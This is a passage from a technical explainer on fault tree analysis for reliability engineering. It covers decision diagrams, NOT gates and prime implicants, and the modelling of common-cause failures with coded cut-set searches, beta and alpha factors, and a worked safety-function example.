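Asking about A, then C, then B takes four questions instead of three, because the program has to ask about C separately for each answer about A. One of the paths also gives {A, C}, which is not minimal, so the program has to remove it. In a large tree, a poor order can make the diagram enormous. In *BDDs Strike Back*, Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) tested their program, Storm-dft, on 215 trees and found it competitive with existing tools, but its ordering still produced some unnecessarily large diagrams.

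A decision diagram also gives an exact probability for the top event, since only one path can happen at a time. If A, B and C each have probability 0.5, the paths add up to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Adding the probabilities of the two cut sets gives 0.75, because it double-counts the case where all three events occur. The difference is tiny when failures are rare. *Application of Binary Decision Diagram Approach for Fault Tree Quantification* (Boufenar and Merrouche, 2025) says that cut sets are sufficient for most nuclear safety assessments but may not be for earthquakes, which make many failures likely.

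*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) combined these methods, using Storm's decision diagrams together with modules on 125 random trees averaging 239 nodes. Calculating the top event's probability generally took less than three seconds per tree, even with a range of possible values for each basic event. *Branch and bound algorithm for efficient reliability analysis* (2026) instead uses earlier results to decide which combinations to examine next. It finds minimal sets for both failure and survival, and its test case was a highway network in Massachusetts.

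Quantum computers cannot yet replace conventional ones for this task. In *Quantum Annealing Approaches for Minimal Cut Set Identification in Fault Trees*, Saidi, Deleplanque and colleagues (2026) used two types of D-Wave machine, which search for good solutions by settling into low-energy states. The machines found various valid solutions but could not find all of them for larger problems. PREP's random search has the same weakness, which matters because a missing cut set could be the most important one.

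### Order and NOT gates

Cut sets do not record the order of failures. For the earlier pump with a spare, an ordinary tree gives the cut set {pump fails, switch fails}, although the switch failure matters only if it happens first. If both orders are equally likely, half of these double failures are harmless and the estimate for this set is twice as high as it should be. The error is conservative, but it could lead a designer to spend money on the wrong part.

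Basgöze and colleagues handle such cases by separating out the branches where order matters. They analyse each with a Markov model, which describes how the system moves from one state to the next, and then replace the branch with a single event that has the calculated probability. Ordinary methods can solve the rest of the tree. The cut sets show each replaced branch as one event, so the analyst has to return to the Markov model to see the order of failures.

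MOCUS deletes any cut set that contains a smaller one. This step assumes that an extra failure can never prevent the top event, which is always true of trees with only AND and OR gates, but a NOT gate can make it false.

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the example of a gas pipe with a valve that should close after a leak (L). If the valve fails to close (V) and the escaping gas meets an ignition source (I), the gas explodes. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it. If the relief valve then fails (R), the pipe bursts near a permanent ignition source and the gas explodes there. The valve's failure therefore helps to cause one explosion and prevents the other.

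Programs give three different answers for this tree:

- **Keep the success:** {L, V, I} and {L, not V, R}. This is accurate, but one set includes a valve that works.
- **Drop the success:** {L, V, I} and {L, R}. This is simpler, on the grounds that valves nearly always work. But {L, R} does not guarantee an explosion, because the valve might also fail and the gas might not ignite.
- **List the prime implicants:** {L, V, I}, {L, not V, R} and {L, R, I}. Prime implicants are the equivalent of minimal cut sets for trees with NOT gates. The third set causes an explosion whether or not the valve closes, although Jahanian considers it a mathematical result more than a realistic scenario.

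If each failure has a probability of 0.05, the top event's exact probability is 0.0025, and dropping the success raises it to about 0.0026. The difference can be larger when failures are common. Nuclear safety studies often include the success of some safety systems in their accident sequences. *Zero-suppressed ternary decision diagram algorithm for solving noncoherent fault trees* (Jung, 2024) introduces a type of decision diagram that keeps those successes to avoid overestimating the risk of core damage. Before comparing lists from two programs, an analyst should check how each one treats NOT gates, because the lists can differ even when the trees are identical.

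## Handling failures that share a cause

Two failures that each have a probability of 0.001 have a joint probability of one in a million only if they are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely. The minimal cut set {A, B} doesn't establish that A and B are independent, because the algebra used to find it doesn't include the reasons why they fail. If one careless repair can cause both failures, the system is little better protected than if it had a single point of failure.

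Jahanian writes that the events in a minimal cut set are independent, and so multiplies their probabilities. Vesely and colleagues treat independence as the best case and warn that the true probability of a set with two or more events may be much higher than the calculated one. Their examples of common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause, are an operator who miscalibrates every sensor and a broken steam line that disables all the instruments in a control panel.

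### Causes that belong in the tree

Some shared causes are specific enough to draw as repeated events, such as the power supply in Ruijters and Stoelinga's computer example. Cooling water, fuel and control signals can go into a tree the same way.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss shared-cause failures in digital controls in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. If one faulty controller can disable several pumps, the analyst should model that link explicitly, even though engineers often call it a common-cause failure. Redundant channels that run the same software are harder to model because an undiscovered bug may make them all fail.

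The second kind of dependence is residual, meaning the analyst knows that it exists but can't name the fault. For example, two pumps may come from the same factory, stand in the same room and have the same maintenance crew. Nobody knows which mistake the crew will make, so there is no particular event to draw. If the analyst can say what fails and how that disables each component, the failure belongs in the tree. Otherwise, the analyst can still search for the cut sets that are at risk.

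### Searching the cut sets

Vesely and colleagues describe a search that needs no probabilities:

1. List the categories of shared cause. Theirs are manufacturer, location, earthquakes, flooding, temperature, humidity, radiation, wear, testing, maintenance, operators, energy sources and dirt.
2. Divide each category into elements, such as individual manufacturers or rooms, and give every basic event a code for each category. In "MV2-183", for example, manual valve 2 has element 1 of the first category, element 8 of the second and element 3 of the third.
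3. Flag every minimal cut set whose events all have the same element in some category.
4. Decide which of the flagged sets need action, using past failures, calculations or engineering judgement.

The pressure tank has three cut sets of order two: S · S1, S · K1 and S · R. Suppose their events have these codes:

| Event | Maker | Location | Maintenance crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: pressure switch fails to open | 1 | Tank | 1 |
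| S1: start switch fails to open | 1 | Control panel | 2 |
| K1: contacts fail to open | 2 | Control panel | 2 |
| R: timer relay fails to open | 2 | Control panel | 1 |

The search flags S · S1 because S and S1 share a maker, and S · R because S and R share a crew. K1 and R have the same maker and location, but no minimal cut set contains both, so a fault that disables both can't burst the tank by itself.

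Step 4 takes the most time. A pressure switch and a push-button may have little in common besides the brand, and the analyst might rule out a shared cause for S · S1 after checking that their contacts are different. S · R is more worrying, because a technician who sets both S and R too high defeats the control and its backup in one visit.

The codes have to be fine enough to separate the components. If the whole plant counts as one location, the search flags every set. The search also misses partial overlaps, so it does not flag a set of three events in which only two share a crew, even though two causes are enough to produce all three failures.

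COMCAN, released in 1976, was the first program to automate the matching. It takes the minimal cut sets and a list of what each event is susceptible to, such as vibration, grit or temperature, and it can apply either of two criteria:

- **Shared cause:** the same cause or condition could affect every event in the set.
- **Shared cause and location:** the same cause could affect every event, and all the components are in the same place as far as that cause is concerned.

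Checking only whether components are sensitive to the same cause suits causes that distance doesn't stop, such as a manufacturing defect or a bad procedure. But this check would also flag two pumps at opposite ends of a site because both are sensitive to grit. Requiring the components to be in the same place as well removes such cases. What counts as one place depends on the cause, since a wall that keeps out grit may not stop vibration.

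BACKFIRE followed in 1977 and let the analyst enter more than one location for a component, which matters for pipes and cables. Two pumps may stand in separate rooms while their power cables run through the same tunnel, and a program that allows only one location per cable could miss a tunnel fire. *User's manual for MOCUS-BACKFIRE* (Heising, 1981) describes a program that combined BACKFIRE's search with MOCUS, so the analyst could enter the fault tree instead of a list of cut sets.

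### Search first, discard later

Dropping improbable minimal cut sets to shorten the list can remove the ones that most need to be checked for shared causes. Suppose a system fails only if six valves all fail, each with a probability of 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that all six fail is 10⁻¹⁸, and any reasonable cutoff removes the set. But if there is a 10⁻⁵ probability that one maintenance error disables all six, the system is about ten trillion times more likely to fail than if the failures were independent.

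Lowering a probability cutoff and solving the tree again doesn't reveal the problem, because the new calculation still treats the valves as independent. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study dealt with this by checking for common causes in the larger cut sets it had left out of its calculation of independent failures. Vesely and colleagues likewise suggest selectively recovering larger sets that look susceptible to a common cause.

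For a tree with too many minimal cut sets to list, the analyst can test the codes directly. To test "room 3", the analyst assumes that only the events with that code have occurred and follows the gates upward. If the top event occurs, at least one minimal cut set lies entirely inside room 3. The test works for any tree that has only AND and OR gates, but it doesn't identify the set.

### Adding a shared event

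Once a set has survived the screening, the analyst can represent the unknown shared cause as an event of its own. Let a mean "A fails alone", b mean "B fails alone" and C mean "a shared cause fails both". The analyst replaces A with an OR gate over a and C, and B with an OR gate over b and C:

AB = (a + C)(b + C) = ab + C

The cut set {A, B} becomes two cut sets, {a, b} and {C}. C is a repeated event, like the power supply, and must have the same name in both places. {C} has order one, so a cutoff on order will keep it.

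*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) models redundant safety channels by giving each channel its own failure event and all the channels one shared event. The tree repeats these events for failures that diagnostics detect, failures that only a proof test reveals and failures that appear only in a real emergency, which makes nine basic events. When a crew repairs one channel after a shared failure, the others are still failed, but an ordinary fault tree has no way to change the shared event into a failure of only those channels.

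With three components, a cause may affect two of them or all three. Let F1, F2 and F3 be the failures of single components, C12, C13 and C23 the shared failures of two, and C123 the shared failure of all three. Component 1 then fails if F1, C12, C13 or C123 occurs. A 2-out-of-3 fault gate over the three components has seven minimal cut sets:

- **Order one:** {C12}, {C13}, {C23}, {C123}
- **Order two:** {F1, F2}, {F1, F3}, {F2, F3}

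Without the shared events, the list has only the last three cut sets, and the system appears to have no single point of failure. If the system fails only when all three components fail, C12 no longer causes system failure by itself, but the pair {F3, C12} does, so two events are still enough instead of three.

A group of n components needs 2ⁿ − 1 events, which is 7 for three components and 255 for eight. Few plants have the data to estimate that many probabilities, so analysts use simpler models.

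### Beta and alpha factors

The simplest is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with the rest of its group. If a component fails with probability Q, it fails alone with probability (1 − β)Q, and the whole group fails together with probability βQ. For two components that must both fail, the total is approximately

(1 − β)²Q² + βQ

The shared term overtakes the independent term when β is about as large as Q. For components that fail once in a thousand demands, this happens when only about one failure in a thousand is shared. The more reliable the components, the lower the β at which common causes dominate.

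The beta factor model ignores causes that affect only some of the components in a group. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US nuclear regulator's guide for its risk analysts, says that plant operators have mostly replaced it with the Multiple Greek Letter model, which adds a factor for the chance that a failure shared by two components also affects a third. The guide still describes the beta factor model as useful when data are scarce.

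The regulator's own plant models use alpha factors. For a group of m components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k of them:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of recorded events in which k components failed. If 95 out of 100 events in groups of two pumps involved one pump and 5 involved both, α₂ is 0.05. In a group of three whose tests take place at staggered times, the NRC gives these probabilities:

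- A particular component fails alone: α₁Q
- A particular pair fails together: ½α₂Q
- All three fail together: α₃Q

The ½ is there because each component belongs to two pairs. For the 2-out-of-3 gate, the four single-event cut sets therefore contribute (1.5α₂ + α₃)Q.

According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), this model has the advantage of separating a component's total failure rate, which is usually well known, from the shared fraction, about which little is generally known.

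Ma and colleagues trace the method to two older reports for the NRC, NUREG/CR-4780 and NUREG/CR-5485. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) provides the factors that the NRC's guide cites as the latest, based on failures from 2006 to 2020. An update with data from 2011 to 2025 was planned for 2026. For two motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the current α₂ is about 0.011.

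Shared failures have become rarer, which makes the factors harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues counted about 33 common-cause events a year at US nuclear plants in 1997–2001, but only about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

The analyst also has to choose the groups. The relevant US standard says to consider operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance, but the NRC's guide says there is no current guidance on how to weigh them. Regulators usually group only redundant components within one system, because that is how they collect the data. This can miss real shared failures. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the pump packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps, although the plant used two types of drive so that the pumps would not fail together. The NRC advises against adding such shared subcomponents to the model because data are scarce, and tells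 analysts to treat them as an uncertainty instead.

### Seven pairs and two hidden single failures

An example from Jahanian shows how much the shared events can matter. An industrial safety function has two ways of detecting a hazard and two valves that act to contain it. The first detection path fails if sensor S1, sensor S2 or logic solver L1 fails. The second fails if sensor S3 or relay R1 fails. The function is lost if both paths fail or both valves do:

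(S1 + S2 + L1)(S3 + R1) + V1 · V2

Multiplying this out gives seven minimal cut sets, all of order two. The probability that a component is unavailable when needed is about 0.0066 for each valve, 0.00088 for each sensor, 0.00056 for the logic solver and less than one in a million for the relay. Jahanian calculates an unavailability of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the whole function, or one failure in 22,000 demands. The two valves account for 95% of this unavailability.

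Jahanian's tree has no shared-cause events, but the valves are identical and so are the sensors. Suppose that β is 0.1 for both groups. One new event, CV, fails both valves, and another, CS, fails all three sensors. Each is a minimal cut set by itself, because losing all the sensors blocks both detection paths. The calculation becomes:

| Contribution | Unavailability |
|---|---|
| CV: shared valve failure | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
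| CS: shared sensor failure | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The seven original pairs, with independent failures only | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| **Total** | **7.8 × 10⁻⁴** |

The function now fails about once in 1,300 demands, about 17 times as often as before. The seven pairs that made up the original list contribute less than 5% of the failure probability.

The value 0.1 is only an illustration. A scoring scheme in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) rates eight subfactors from A to E and adds up the points. All A's give a β of 0.3 and all E's give 0.001. Across that range, the result for this safety function changes as follows:

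| β | Unavailability | Compared with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 times |
| 0.01 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 times |
| 0.1 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 17 times |
| 0.3 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 50 times |

Leaving out shared causes can also lead to the wrong design decision. Suppose the owner considers adding a third identical valve, so that all three must fail before the hazard goes uncontained. If failures are independent, the extra valve makes the function about 20 times more reliable. With a β of 0.1, it cuts the unavailability by less than 5%, because CV disables the third valve too. The beta factor is somewhat pessimistic here, since some shared causes would leave one valve working. The example still gives reason to doubt the advice of Vesely and colleagues that figures based on independence remain useful for relative comparisons. Such comparisons are safe only if the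 designs have similar exposure to shared causes.

### Are the factors too crude?

A factor of 0.1 can look like a number the analyst added for lack of a better one, and it doesn't identify the cause. The nuclear industry has made a similar complaint about alpha factors, arguing that when an inspector is assessing a failure caused by the environment, the calculation shouldn't include the chance of shared design errors.

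Ma and colleagues describe one response, which is to calculate separate alpha factors for five groups of causes: component faults, design, environment, people and "other". For two motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is about 0.035 for environmental causes, three times the general figure. But dividing a small set of events five ways leaves little data in each group, so the estimates combine different types of components and failures. The categories also often don't match the deficiency an inspector has found. For now, Ma and colleagues prefer factors based on data for the type of component, such as valves or pumps, regardless of cause.

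The factors are rough, but leaving them out sets β to zero, which is a more extreme assumption than any value in the scoring scheme and conflicts with the record of actual failures. An analyst who distrusts 0.1 can show the result for several values, as in the table above, and see whether the decision changes.

The complaint that β doesn't identify causes is fairer. The owner of the two valves can't tell from a β of 0.1 whether to change the supplier or the maintenance schedule. The analyst has to go back to the coded cut sets to find out what the valves have in common. Buying one valve from another manufacturer may help less than expected. The NRC points out that diesel generators of different designs are still likely to share an environment and maintenance practices.
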